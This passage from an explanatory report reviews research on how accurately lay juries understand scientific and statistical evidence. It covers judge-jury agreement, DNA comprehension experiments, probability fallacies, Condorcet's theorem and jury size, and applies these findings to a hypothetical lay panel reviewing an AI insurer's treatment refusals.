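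Jurors can also misunderstand evidence without reaching a wrong verdict, because the verdict may not depend on it. Hans describes a trade secrets trial that the legal scholar Richard Lempert studied, in which the chemistry seemed to confuse the jurors. With one exception, Lempert still found their preferred verdicts sensible, because a fair decision didn't require a chemist's understanding. This is reassuring about juries in general, but less so about the invented insurance case, where the whole dispute is about the medical evidence.

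### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement can be turned into an estimate of accuracy with two assumptions. Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability p, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². With 78% agreement,

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.78

which gives p = (1 + √0.56)/2, or about 0.87. Judge and jury would each be right in 87% of cases. The equation has a second solution, 13%, because two people who are nearly always wrong also tend to agree. Choosing the higher figure means assuming that juries do better than a coin toss.

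Independence is hard to believe, since the same convincing liar can fool both. Let s be the share of cases in which both are wrong. They are both right in 0.78 − s of cases. In the 22% where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, which adds 0.11 to their average accuracy. That average is therefore

(0.78 − s) + 0.11 = 0.89 − s

If judge and jury make mistakes independently, both are wrong in only about 1.6% of cases (s = 0.016), which again gives an average accuracy of 87%. Each additional percentage point of cases in which both are wrong lowers that average by one point. Suppose the evidence in one trial out of ten misleads both judge and jury, and they err independently in the rest. Agreement of 78% then implies that each is right only 77% of the time. The agreement rate alone can't be used to distinguish these two situations.

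Spencer's published estimate uses a more general version of this formula and leaves out trials in which the jury couldn't reach a verdict, whereas the 78% figure counts half of them as convictions and half as acquittals. Without those trials, judges and juries agree 80% of the time in the older study and 77% in the newer one, and the estimated accuracy of juries is 89% and 87%. Spencer regards these figures as optimistic, because judges are probably at least as accurate as juries and probably make some of the same mistakes. If judges are ten points more accurate, the estimates for juries fall to 84% and 82%. The 89% and 87% estimates would be too low only if juries were clearly better than judges, or if one tended to be right where the other was wrong.

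When applied separately to cases with clear and close evidence, the formula gives an accuracy of about 95% in clear cases and 72% in close ones. Patients may dispute a refusal even when the evidence against them is overwhelming, so a panel would see some clear cases. But if the insurer settles the clear cases early, the panel will mostly hear close ones, and 72% will be a better estimate of its accuracy than 87%.

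For the newer trials, Spencer also fitted a statistical model that used judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence. It estimated that juries were right 83% to 85% of the time and judges 87% to 88%. Unlike the simple formula, the model estimates the two kinds of error separately, so its results can be expressed in the terms used here for AI disputes, with the prosecution's charge as the disputed decision and an acquittal as an overturn. In the version Spencer uses for the main results, 28% of the defendants were not guilty (e = 0.28). Juries acquitted 75% of these defendants (r = 0.75) and 14% of the guilty ones (f = 0.14).

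On these figures, about two-thirds of jury acquittals were right. If the courts had convicted everyone who stood trial, 28% of the outcomes would have been wrong, and juries reduced this to 17%. The judges would have acquitted 63% of the innocent and 2% of the guilty, for an error rate of 12%. Juries therefore rejected more of the wrong charges than judges would have, but also many more of the right ones.

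These estimates are very uncertain. The model doesn't allow for strong but misleading evidence that fools judge and jury together, so it probably overstates the accuracy of both. The trials weren't a representative sample, and Spencer warns that the results justify nothing beyond further studies. The values of r and f from criminal trials also can't simply be applied to a panel that may step in only for clear error, because the standard of proof differs. A criminal jury has to acquit unless the prosecution removes all reasonable doubt, while such a panel has to uphold the decision when in doubt.

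### Thirteen complex trials

Lempert (1993), in *Civil Juries and Complex Cases*, examined thirteen trials individually. Lempert chose them because they were long or dealt with a difficult subject, and because scholars or journalists had already looked closely at how the jury coped. They included the trade secrets case and trials about polluted groundwater, asbestos, junk bonds and competition between companies. Hans reports that Lempert rated how defensible each verdict was, and that eleven rated high or moderate and two rated low.

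Lempert traced the weak verdicts to two causes, one of which was unrebutted testimony. In the asbestos trial, several plaintiffs had asbestosis, a lung disease, in varying degrees. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, and the defence called no witness to explain that it develops differently in different people. The jurors concluded that every plaintiff would eventually become as ill as the sickest, and they set the damages accordingly.

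The other cause was a confusing verdict form, the list of questions a jury must answer. In a trial about polluted groundwater, the jurors didn't understand one question and asked the judge what it meant. The judge's answer confused them further, so they had to guess, and they guessed wrong. Their answers contradicted one another, and the court threw out the verdict.

Hans fairly points out that lawyers and judges were more to blame for these failures than jurors, but that doesn't make the outcome more accurate. If the insurer's advocate leaves a misleading statistic unexplained and the patient's advocate fails to notice, the panel will probably get the case wrong, however carefully it listens. The asbestos jurors had no reason to suspect a mistake, because everything they heard was consistent. A bad verdict form is easier to fix, since an organisation can test its questions on other people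 before a panel answers them.

Lempert rated eleven of the thirteen verdicts defensible, which is encouraging, but defensible is a lower standard than correct. In a close case, a verdict for either side may be defensible, though only one can be right about the facts. Lempert also knew the verdicts when rating them, and the trials were too few and too unusual to give an error rate for complex cases.

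### Malpractice verdicts and doctors' ratings

Medical malpractice trials are closer to the invented case. A jury decides whether a doctor's treatment fell below an acceptable standard, and researchers can ask other doctors to judge the same treatment from the records. *Twenty Years of Evidence on the Outcomes of Malpractice Claims* (Peters, 2009) reviews studies of this kind. Doctors won 80% to 90% of the trials with weak evidence of negligence, about 70% of the borderline ones and about half of those with strong evidence.

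Verdicts therefore follow the medical evidence to some extent. Contrary to what many doctors fear, jurors who disagree with the reviewers more often clear a doctor whom the reviewers would blame than blame one whom they would clear. If we assume that the reviewers were always right, and count a verdict for the patient as overturning the doctor's decision, r would be about 0.5 and f between 0.1 and 0.2. With f at 0.1, a panel would reduce errors only if more than 17% of the disputed decisions were wrong. With f at 0.2, the threshold would be 29%.

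Juries may be more or less accurate than these studies suggest. Insurers tend to settle claims they expect to lose, so cases that look strong on paper but still go to trial may have a weakness the reviewers missed. Reviewers also disagree with one another, and some were assessing claims for an insurer or a hospital. Juries hear witnesses the reviewers never meet. And because the patient has to prove negligence, a verdict for the doctor may mean only that the jury was undecided. Even so, these studies are more relevant to medical AI disputes than studies of how often juries and judges agree, because the reviewers know the subject.

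### Choosing a comparison for AI disputes

Hans argues that jurors need to understand the science only well enough to apply it to the case, and that juries should be compared with judges, because a judge would decide the case if there were no jury. By the same reasoning, a lay panel for AI disputes should be compared with letting the AI's decision stand or having an expert review it. A panel that is right 87% of the time compares well with trial judges, but it would add errors if the AI system were right in 95% of the disputed cases. It might also be a poor choice if a doctor could review the same refusals more accurately at a reasonable cost.

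An insurer can't fill this gap by counting how often its panel agrees with the AI. Juries in the judge-jury studies reached their verdicts without knowing what the judge would have decided, but an appeal panel already knows the AI's answer, so frequent agreement may just be deference.

A better method would be to have a doctor judge a sample of the disputes without seeing the AI's answer or the panel's ruling. Spencer recommends a similar check on juries, in which a retired judge or another expert gives a second verdict, and suggests including cases in which the right answer will later become known. The doctor could also be wrong. If the doctor and the AI both relied on the same flawed medical trial, they would make the same mistake, and the panel would appear wrong whenever it corrected them.

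### A verdict on Tesla's Autopilot

Real juries in cases about automated systems often have to answer questions that none of these comparisons could settle. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot can steer, brake and maintain the car's speed, but the driver has to stay alert. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the parked car. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

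On 1 August 2025, a Miami jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jury set the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The jurors deliberated for about seven hours.

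The plaintiffs argued that the design was flawed because drivers could use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for, the car checked their attention mainly through their hands on the wheel, and automatic braking didn't respond to vehicles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) describes two tests for a design defect under Florida law. Under the first, a design is defective if the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the car was unreasonably unsafe without it. The jury had to judge the car by the technical knowledge available when it was built, not in 2025.

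Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and overriding the car's cruise control. Engineers could test that factual claim, but no test could show whether Tesla's share of the blame was 33% rather than 20% or 50%, or what an ordinary consumer should have expected. The jury was expressing a community's view of how much care a company owes to strangers, which is arguably what civil juries are for. Its verdict is a poor guide to how well the same people would judge whether an AI system's answer was right.

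The effect of the division of blame also depended on who was suing. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that if a driver had sued and the jury had divided the blame in the same way, the driver would have recovered nothing in most states.

In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Kalven and Zeisel measured whether judges would have reached the same verdict themselves, but a judge ruling on such a request decides only whether a reasonable jury could have reached it. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026).

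An earlier jury had sided with Tesla over another fatal crash. InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury deliberated for four days in 2023 and found, by nine votes to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect. Both juries could still be right. In the earlier case, Tesla said that the driver had been drinking and that Autopilot might not have been on. Also, a manufacturing defect is a fault in how a particular car was built, not in the model's design.

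## What lay people understand of scientific and statistical evidence

To decide whether the treatment in the invented insurance case works, panel members would have to follow the expert testimony, judge whether the studies behind it were sound, and give figures such as "95% accurate" their proper weight. Lay people seem fairly good at following testimony, less reliable at judging studies, and worst at weighing figures.

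### Two DNA experts and sixty mock juries

Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004), in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, ran an unusually realistic experiment. They recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware, but weren't needed that day, and divided them into 60 juries of eight. Each jury watched a filmed trial of about an hour and then tried to reach a unanimous verdict. Jurors answered questions about the science before and after they deliberated.

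In the film, a man stood trial for robbing a bank. The robber had thrown away a sweatshirt, and two hairs in its hood matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers, and everyone in the same maternal line shares it, so it identifies people much less precisely than the DNA in the cell nucleus. Both experts agreed that the hairs matched, but they disagreed about how many other local men would match too. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) gives the prosecution expert's estimate as six in a population of 29,000, not counting the defendant's maternal relatives, and the defence expert's as 57.

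The gap came from heteroplasmy, in which some of a person's mitochondria carry a slightly different DNA sequence from the rest. A laboratory therefore can't rule out a man whose sequence differs from the sample at a single position, so the defence expert also counted these near matches. The prosecutor told the jury that heteroplasmy was irrelevant because the defendant didn't have it. This was wrong because the issue was how many other men the test had failed to exclude.

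Most jurors picked up the basic biology. Before deliberating, 89% knew that nuclear DNA is better at identifying people than mitochondrial DNA, and 84% knew that mitochondrial DNA doesn't come from both parents. They could also reason from what they had learned. The defendant mentioned a half-brother with the same father but a different mother. Neither the lawyers nor the experts explained that this man's DNA wouldn't be expected to match, but after deliberating, 90% of jurors correctly answered a question about such a brother.

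Overall, however, jurors answered an average of only 5.6 of the eight questions correctly before deliberating. Most of the questions were true or false, so guessing every time would have got about four right. Jurors also had more trouble with points on which the two sides disagreed. Two-thirds correctly said that heteroplasmy still mattered, but *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) reports that several jurors repeated the prosecutor's mistake in the recorded deliberations. One thought it "kind of washes away a lot of the defense case". Advocates in the insurance case would spend most of their time on disputed points, so jurors' grasp of those points is a better guide to a panel's performance than their answers about inheritance.

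Education affected scores most, and courses in science and mathematics also helped. Deliberation raised the average only from 5.6 to 5.8, although Hans reports that jurors with less education, who started with lower scores, gained the most. Discussion seems to have helped mainly with facts that one juror could pass on to another. For example, the share of jurors who knew roughly how much of the DNA sequence the laboratory compares rose from 58% to 68%. When Dann and colleagues added two questions about probability to the test, deliberation no longer significantly changed the total score.

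Jurors who understood more of the evidence also tended to think the defendant was more likely to be guilty. Before deliberation, those who couldn't make any correct statements about mitochondrial DNA put the chance that he was the robber at 55% on average, while those who made at least two put it at 74%. The better-informed jurors may have seen how strong the match was, but Hans and colleagues point out that educated jurors may simply be more inclined to believe the prosecution.

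### Notes, questions, checklists and notebooks

The experiment also tested four aids. Ten juries had none, and the other fifty could take notes. Some of these could also send written questions to an expert, use a checklist that went through the DNA evidence step by step, or consult a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary. Ten juries had all four aids. The average scores out of eight were as follows:

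| Aids available | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |

Jurors liked the aids and said they helped, but no group scored significantly higher than the group without any. After deliberation, the groups with a checklist, a notebook or all four aids scored significantly higher than the group with only notes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the notes-only group had the lowest average of all. The evidence is strongest for the notebook, since juries with one also outscored those without one overall, though by only about 0.4 of a question.

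The effects may have been small partly because jurors made little use of some aids. Although 86% of those with a checklist said they had looked at it, only two of the 20 juries tried to work through it together, and both gave up about halfway. Only 22% of jurors who could ask a question did so. Most of the others saw no need, and 8% said they didn't understand the material well enough to ask. Those who asked had taken more science and mathematics courses, so the jurors who most needed answers may have been the least likely to ask.

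Dann and colleagues suggest that the checklist and notebook worked better because they gave jurors guidance, while notes and questions depended on jurors' own initiative. Notes might also matter more in a trial that lasts weeks than in one that lasts an hour, because jurors have more to forget. For an insurance panel, a short notebook with the main figures and a glossary would be cheap and might help a little, but whoever writes the notebook can influence the result. In court, the judge supervises the contents and settles disputes between the parties. A panel would need someone independent of the insurer to do the same.

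### Spotting a flawed study

Jurors can follow an expert's account of a study and still not notice that the study is bad. Suppose the patient's advocate cites research in which 60% of patients improved after the treatment. This means little without a control group, a set of similar patients who didn't receive the treatment, because as many might have improved anyway. According to survey figures that Hans cites, 60% of American adults can identify the value of a control group and 50% can recognise a scientific hypothesis.

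If the insurer drew five people at random from this population, there would be a 99% chance that at least one understood control groups, but only a 68% chance that most did. In almost a third of panels, the members who understood would have to convince a majority who didn't. Noticing that an expert hasn't mentioned a control group is also harder than choosing the right answer in a survey.

According to *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, some researchers conclude that jurors are poor at telling weak scientific evidence from strong, while others think jurors have some ability to do so.

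Hans describes an experiment by Levett and Kovera in which community members read a case summary with either high- or low-quality expert testimony. They recognised the difference, though hearing an opposing expert made them more sceptical of both kinds. The article on child sexual abuse testimony describes a 2011 experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which people distinguished weak from strong evidence when they saw it alone, but less well when it was part of a case.

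A likely explanation is that jurors build a story of what happened as they listen. They easily accept evidence that fits the story and may disregard evidence that doesn't. A panel that already pictures a sick patient and an uncaring insurer may not look hard for flaws in a study that supports the patient. A quiz on research methods, taken outside any case, would therefore probably overstate how well panel members would do in a hearing.

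Jurors sometimes don't get the information they need to judge an expert. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined expert reports and testimony in an Australian case and found that they tended to omit or gloss over critical information, particularly about the experts' ability and consistency. Jurors can't make up for missing information by reasoning better. If the insurer's advocate doesn't say how often the system is wrong about illnesses like the patient's, a panel can only notice the omission and ask about it.

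### Credentials and content

Jurors who doubt that they can follow the science may judge the expert instead, using something easier to assess, such as the expert's education. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, cite research suggesting that jurors rely more on an expert's credentials as the scientific techniques become more complex. This is worrying for AI disputes, because a panel might stop assessing the content when it is hardest to understand.

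*Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) summarises experiments with fingerprint and bite-mark evidence in which Nicholas Schweitzer found something similar. The forensic expert's experience seemed to influence jurors more than whether scientists had validated the method. Experience can't replace validation, because an expert can spend thirty years using a method that doesn't work. However, the expert's experience didn't seem to affect the verdicts.

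In another of these experiments, the expert conceded that the analysis might contain errors. This made bite-mark evidence less persuasive but fingerprint analysis more credible. Schweitzer thinks jurors may have trusted fingerprints before the trial. If so, an advocate for a well-regarded AI system might gain credibility by admitting that it sometimes makes mistakes, without saying how often.

Real jurors seem more interested in the content of expert testimony. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) examined 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may submit written questions, using those questions and recordings of the trials and deliberations. Jurors addressed 257 of their 829 questions to experts. Hans reports that only 5.8% of those 257, or about 15, concerned credentials or experience. A third were about what had caused the harm.

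Almost half of the questions involved what Diamond and colleagues call "cross-checking", in which jurors compare pieces of evidence to decide which witness or account to believe. Even questions that seem trivial could have a serious purpose. One juror asked the height of a man whom an expert had used as a stand-in for the plaintiff when reconstructing the accident. A difference in height from the plaintiff could have undermined the reconstruction.

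These questions show that many jurors think about what experts say, but credentials may still influence them. A juror who trusts a famous professor has little reason to ask anything, and lawyers usually present an expert's qualifications before jurors can ask about them. If Arizona's jurors were like Delaware's, those who asked questions also knew more science than the rest. The recorded deliberations are better evidence. In them, jurors discussed credentials but also tried to work out whether the experts were right, and those who understood the evidence best tended to have the most influence.

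The laboratory and courtroom findings may both be correct. An experimenter can give one expert a much better CV than another and keep everything else the same. In a real lawsuit, both sides try to hire someone impressive, so the experts' credentials partly cancel out. Real trials also give lawyers more time to explain difficult points, and Arizona's jurors could ask about anything they had missed. But an experiment can detect an influence that jurors don't notice in themselves and so would never mention in a deliberation.

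More recent experiments also suggest that credentials matter less than the explanation. Gittings and colleagues ran three studies in which 1,853 mock jurors read an expert's testimony about DNA left by touch. Whether the expert had a PhD or a bachelor's degree had no consistent effect on verdicts. Jurors who found the explanation more satisfying were more likely to see the witness as an expert, and in turn to reach the verdict the testimony supported.

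This is reassuring only if satisfying explanations tend to be correct. The researchers acknowledge that people can be satisfied with an explanation that specialists would reject. A panel that ignored advocates' credentials and judged them by the clarity of their explanations could still reach the wrong decision if the clearer advocate was wrong.

### Attitudes to science and preferred conclusions

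Jurors also bring opinions about science to a trial. In the Delaware experiment, jurors who worried about science, for example that it changed life too fast, did worse on the comprehension test even after the researchers controlled for education. Enthusiasm for science made no difference. About a quarter of jurors thought it at least somewhat likely that someone had contaminated the DNA sample, although the defence never suggested this and the prosecution's expert had described the precautions against it. Non-white jurors were more likely to suspect contamination. Hans and colleagues relate these jurors' greater doubts about the evidence to the history of scientific abuse against minorities and to lower trust in the police and courts.

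People also judge evidence partly by whether they like its conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In a classic experiment that Hans describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other finding that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and reading about both moved their views further apart.

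Education doesn't necessarily protect against this. One study found that people with greater scientific literacy were more biased when evaluating information about climate change. Choosing only graduates for the insurance panel would probably improve its understanding of the medical evidence, but a graduate who distrusts insurers, or who thinks AI is always right, might be better at finding reasons to keep that opinion.

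### What a 1% match proves

Even people who have followed everything else have trouble with figures. Suppose an expert testifies that 1% of men would match a hair by chance, and that 10,000 men could have left it. Assume that the robber left the hair. The robber matches, and so do about 100 of the other men. Without other evidence, the chance that a man who matches is the robber is about 1 in 101, or 1%.

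If there are 10,000 possible robbers and an innocent man has a 1% chance of matching, about 100 innocent men will match as well as the robber. A man who matches therefore has about a 99% chance of being innocent. The *prosecutor's fallacy* is to argue that he has only a 1% chance of being innocent, because that is an innocent man's chance of matching. The *defence attorney's fallacy* is to argue that the match is worthless because 100 other men would match too. But the match narrows the possible robbers from 10,000 to about 101, which makes the defendant almost 100 times as likely to be guilty.

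To use the match properly, jurors have to combine it with the other evidence. If b is the chance of guilt based on everything except the DNA, Bayes' theorem gives the chance after a 1% match as

b / (b + (1 − b) × 0.01)

If the chance of guilt based on the other evidence is 1%, the match raises it to 50%. A 10% chance rises to 92%, and a 50% chance rises to 99%. The prosecutor's figure is therefore right only if the chance of guilt was already 50% before the test.

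Dann and colleagues asked their jurors whether the DNA evidence showed that there was about a 1% chance that someone other than the defendant had committed the crime. Only 43% rejected this statement before deliberating, and only 32% did afterwards, even though the prosecutor in the film had avoided making the argument. Some of those who didn't reject it may have reasoned correctly, because a juror who thought guilt was as likely as not before considering the DNA, and who took the chance of a false match to be 1%, would arrive at about 1%. But the fall from 43% to 32% does not suggest that discussion helped.

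The defence lawyer did use the opposite fallacy, arguing that the match was irrelevant because many other people could have left the hairs. Only 51% of jurors rejected this argument, both before and after deliberation. In a separate question, 57% of jurors who first favoured acquittal and 38% of those who first favoured conviction agreed that the defendant had only a 1 in 57 chance of being the robber. That figure ignores the other evidence against him.

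It is hard to predict which mistake people will make. Dann and colleagues review six earlier experiments on DNA statistics. Three found that people gave the figures too little weight, and one found that they gave them too much. In one of the six, Schklar and Diamond told some students that the chance of a coincidental match was one in a billion and that the laboratory made errors 2% of the time. The chance of a false match is then about 2%, because the one in a billion adds almost nothing. Students made systematic errors in combining the two figures, even after simple instructions.

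Presenting the same statistics differently can help people understand them much better. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave 127 German law students and 27 professional judges a rape case with a DNA match and asked how likely it was that the defendant was the source. When the chances of coincidence and laboratory error were given as percentages, fewer than 1% of the students and 12.5% of the judges answered correctly. When the researchers also said how many men in the country would test positive, including false positives, 43% of the students and 68% of the judges answered correctly. The judges' poor results with percentages suggest that replacing a lay panel with lawyers wouldn't solve the problem.

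### What "95% accurate" implies about one refusal

Suppose the insurer's advocate tells the panel that the AI system is 95% accurate. The advocate could mean at least two different things, so the panel can't conclude from that figure alone that this refusal has a 95% chance of being right.

One possibility is that 95% of the system's refusals are right, as in the earlier example, where it refused 1,000 treatments and was wrong about 50. Another is that the system gives the right answer for 95% of the treatments that would work and 95% of those that wouldn't. If it receives 10,000 requests and the treatment would work in 9,000 of them, it wrongly refuses 450 (5% of 9,000) and rightly refuses 950 (95% of 1,000). So 32% of its 1,400 refusals are wrong.

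Concluding from "95% accurate" in this second sense that only 5% of refusals are wrong is a version of the prosecutor's fallacy. The system refuses 5% of the treatments that would work, but those make up 32% of all its refusals.

The panel also sees only the refusals that patients dispute. Suppose, as before, that 60% of the wrongly refused patients complain, along with 70 of the 950 who were rightly refused:

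| | 95% of refusals are right | 95% right for each kind of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Wrong refusals | 50 | 450 |
| Wrong refusals that patients dispute | 30 | 270 |
| Right refusals that patients dispute | 70 | 70 |
| Disputed refusals that are wrong (e) | 30% | 79% |

An insurer could truthfully call the system 95% accurate in both situations, even though most of the refusals the panel reviews are right in one and wrong in the other.

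The panel then has to combine this starting point with the evidence about the particular patient. Suppose the insurer's advocate presents a medical finding that is four times as likely to appear when a refusal is right as when it is wrong. If 30% of disputed refusals are wrong, the finding lowers the chance that this one is wrong to about 10%. If 79% are wrong, it lowers the chance only to just under 50%. Two panels that understand the medicine equally well could therefore have good reason to rule differently if they start from different error rates.

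The patient's advocate might make the opposite mistake and argue that refusals from a system with hundreds of errors aren't evidence of anything. In the second situation, 10% of all requested treatments wouldn't work, compared with 68% of the refused ones. A refusal is therefore real evidence against the treatment, though far from conclusive.

A panel that hears "95% accurate" should ask for counts: how many disputed refusals an independent doctor has checked, how many of those were wrong, and how many involved patients with the same illness as the patient in the case. It should also ask who decided the correct answers when the insurer tested the system. If the insurer used its own staff's past decisions, the 95% measures only how often the system agrees with those decisions, including the mistaken ones.

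## Voting, panel size and group discussion

Some members of a panel will understand the evidence and others won't, so the ruling depends partly on how the panel combines their opinions. The panel can count votes, or its members can talk until they agree, as most juries do. A vote cancels out mistakes that members make separately. Discussion can correct a mistake before anyone votes, but it can also spread one.

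### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how accurate a majority vote is. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. Everyone votes for the answer they believe, everyone has the same chance p of being right, and one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If k is the number of correct votes, the chance that the majority is right is

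Σ [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

added up over every k greater than n/2. For three people this comes to p³ + 3p²(1 − p), because either all three are right or exactly one is wrong, which can happen in three ways. With p = 0.60, the result is 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%.

As long as p is above one half, the majority is more accurate than its members, and its accuracy approaches 100% as n grows. If p is below one half, extra members make the majority worse:

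| Chance that each member is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 39% | 37% |

People can easily do worse than a coin toss on a hard question. In the Delaware DNA experiment, only 43% of jurors rejected the prosecutor's fallacy before deliberating. Five of those jurors, voting by majority, would have rejected it only 37% of the time.

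Voting can help even when panel members are poor at spotting an AI system's errors. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, people rejected about 38% of the model's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones, which raised the error rate from 25% to 29%. If five such people voted, their mistakes were independent and every case was equally hard, a majority would reject 28% of the wrong answers but only 4% of the right ones, and the error rate would fall to 21%. The panel would correct fewer mistakes than one person working alone, but it would reject far fewer right answers, because three people rarely object to the same right answer by chance. If all five found the same answers persuasive, however, they would vote alike and the error rate would stay at 29%.

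### When everyone makes the same mistake

Drawing members at random makes their first votes independent in any one case. For that case, p is the share of the population who would get it right after hearing the evidence. A very large panel therefore decides each case as most of the population would, even when most people would get it wrong.

Suppose that in one case out of five, the side that should lose has an argument that misleads everybody, and that each person is right 70% of the time in the other cases. One person is then right in 0.8 × 0.70 = 56% of all cases. A panel of five deciding by majority vote is right in 84% of the cases without the misleading argument, or 0.8 × 0.84 = 67% of all cases. No panel, however large, can exceed 80%. An insurer that knew only the 56% figure and applied Condorcet's formula would expect almost perfect accuracy from a panel of a thousand.

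The insurer couldn't detect the problem from the vote count either. In this example, members who aren't misled disagree so often that all five vote the same way only 17% of the time, while a misled panel is always unanimous, so 60% of unanimous votes would be wrong. A real argument would rarely mislead everyone, but the example shows why an insurer shouldn't treat agreement as proof that the panel is right. The same problem limits what a majority vote of debate judges, which Irving and colleagues suggested, could achieve.

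If a misleading argument persuades only some people, a small panel can be more accurate than a large one. In 2014, the biologists Kao and Couzin mathematically modelled groups whose members rely partly on a shared cue, such as something they can all see, and partly on their own information. They found that small groups were often the most accurate. For example, suppose a vivid argument points to the right answer in 70% of cases. Half the population follows it, and the other half ignores it and is right 80% of the time. Then 90% of people get the case right when the argument is sound, but only 40% do when it is misleading.

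One person would be right 75% of the time, a panel of five 79% and a panel of eleven 77%. An enormous panel would be right only 70% of the time, because it would always follow the vivid argument. A small panel can do better because the people who ignore the argument are sometimes in the majority by chance. Five is the best size only for these numbers, and if the argument were less misleading, the best size would be larger.

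Navajas and colleagues found another reason to favour small groups in an experiment published in 2018. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of only four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual first estimates. Discussion seems to have removed errors that averaging could not. However, the participants were estimating numbers, and no advocate was trying to mislead them. An insurer that copied the method would also need several panels for each dispute, which would cost more than one panel of five.

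### Six jurors or twelve

The best evidence on panel size comes from a long debate over American juries. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the US Supreme Court allowed states to use six jurors in criminal trials, partly because it believed that juries of six and twelve reached much the same verdicts. In *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury*, Smith and Saks (2008) point out that none of the six "experiments" the Court cited offered real evidence. One was an announcement of a future study, and another reported the impressions of a court clerk and three lawyers.

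In 1997, Saks and Marti combined 17 studies of 2,061 juries with about 15,000 jurors. Nine used real juries and eight used mock juries. Larger juries deliberated longer, by an average of 44 minutes in the real cases. They were also more likely to end without a verdict, a result that appeared in 11 of the 15 studies that measured it. Members of larger juries remembered the evidence more accurately, although only two studies tested this. Other evidence on memory is mixed. Smith and Saks describe a later experiment with 567 people in which twelve-person juries recalled more of the relevant evidence. However, *Juries in flux* (Parisi and Singh, 2025) cites a 1979 study by Kerr and MacCoun as finding similar recall in juries of six or more.

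The clearest difference was in who sat on the jury. If a tenth of the population belongs to some group, the chance that a random panel of n people includes at least one member of it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 72% for twelve people, 47% for six and 41% for five. Lawyers can reject some jurors, so real juries aren't random samples, but the pattern holds. Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues, in *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, cite a study of 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, where a quarter of potential jurors were Black. Only 2.1% of the twelve-person juries had no Black member, compared with 28.1% of the six-person juries. The same arithmetic applies to knowledge, so if one person in ten knows from experience how insurers word their refusals, most random panels of five will include no one who does.

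Saks and Marti measured consistency rather than accuracy, because nobody knew which verdicts were right. A jury counted as consistent if it reached the same outcome as most juries that heard the same mock trial. Larger juries did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.26). This doesn't rule out a real advantage. If each member is right 60% of the time, Condorcet's formula implies that a panel of eleven is only seven percentage points more likely to be right than a panel of five. Researchers would need more than 600 panels of each size to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

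### The Supreme Court case on six-person juries

The Supreme Court is now reconsidering *Williams* in the case of Hamed Kian, a Florida chiropractor. Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors* that a jury convicted Kian of practising with a suspended licence. The jury had six members and found him guilty on five charges, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center (2026), a legal campaign group that supports him. On 15 June 2026, the Court agreed to hear the case, which Florida had opposed in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026). The Court has not yet ruled and will hear oral argument on 13 January 2027, according to its docket for *Hamed Kian, Petitioner v. Florida* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

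Calabresi, Diamond and ten other scholars told the Court that smaller juries are less reliable. The group includes Hans, Lempert and Saks, whose own research is part of the evidence. Its argument relies heavily on sampling theory, which predicts that the average of twelve opinions varies only about 70% as much as the average of six. The scholars quote an estimate that over two-thirds of twelve-person juries would award damages close to the community's average, compared with half of six-person juries. Six-person juries would also be four times as likely to make an extremely high or low award.

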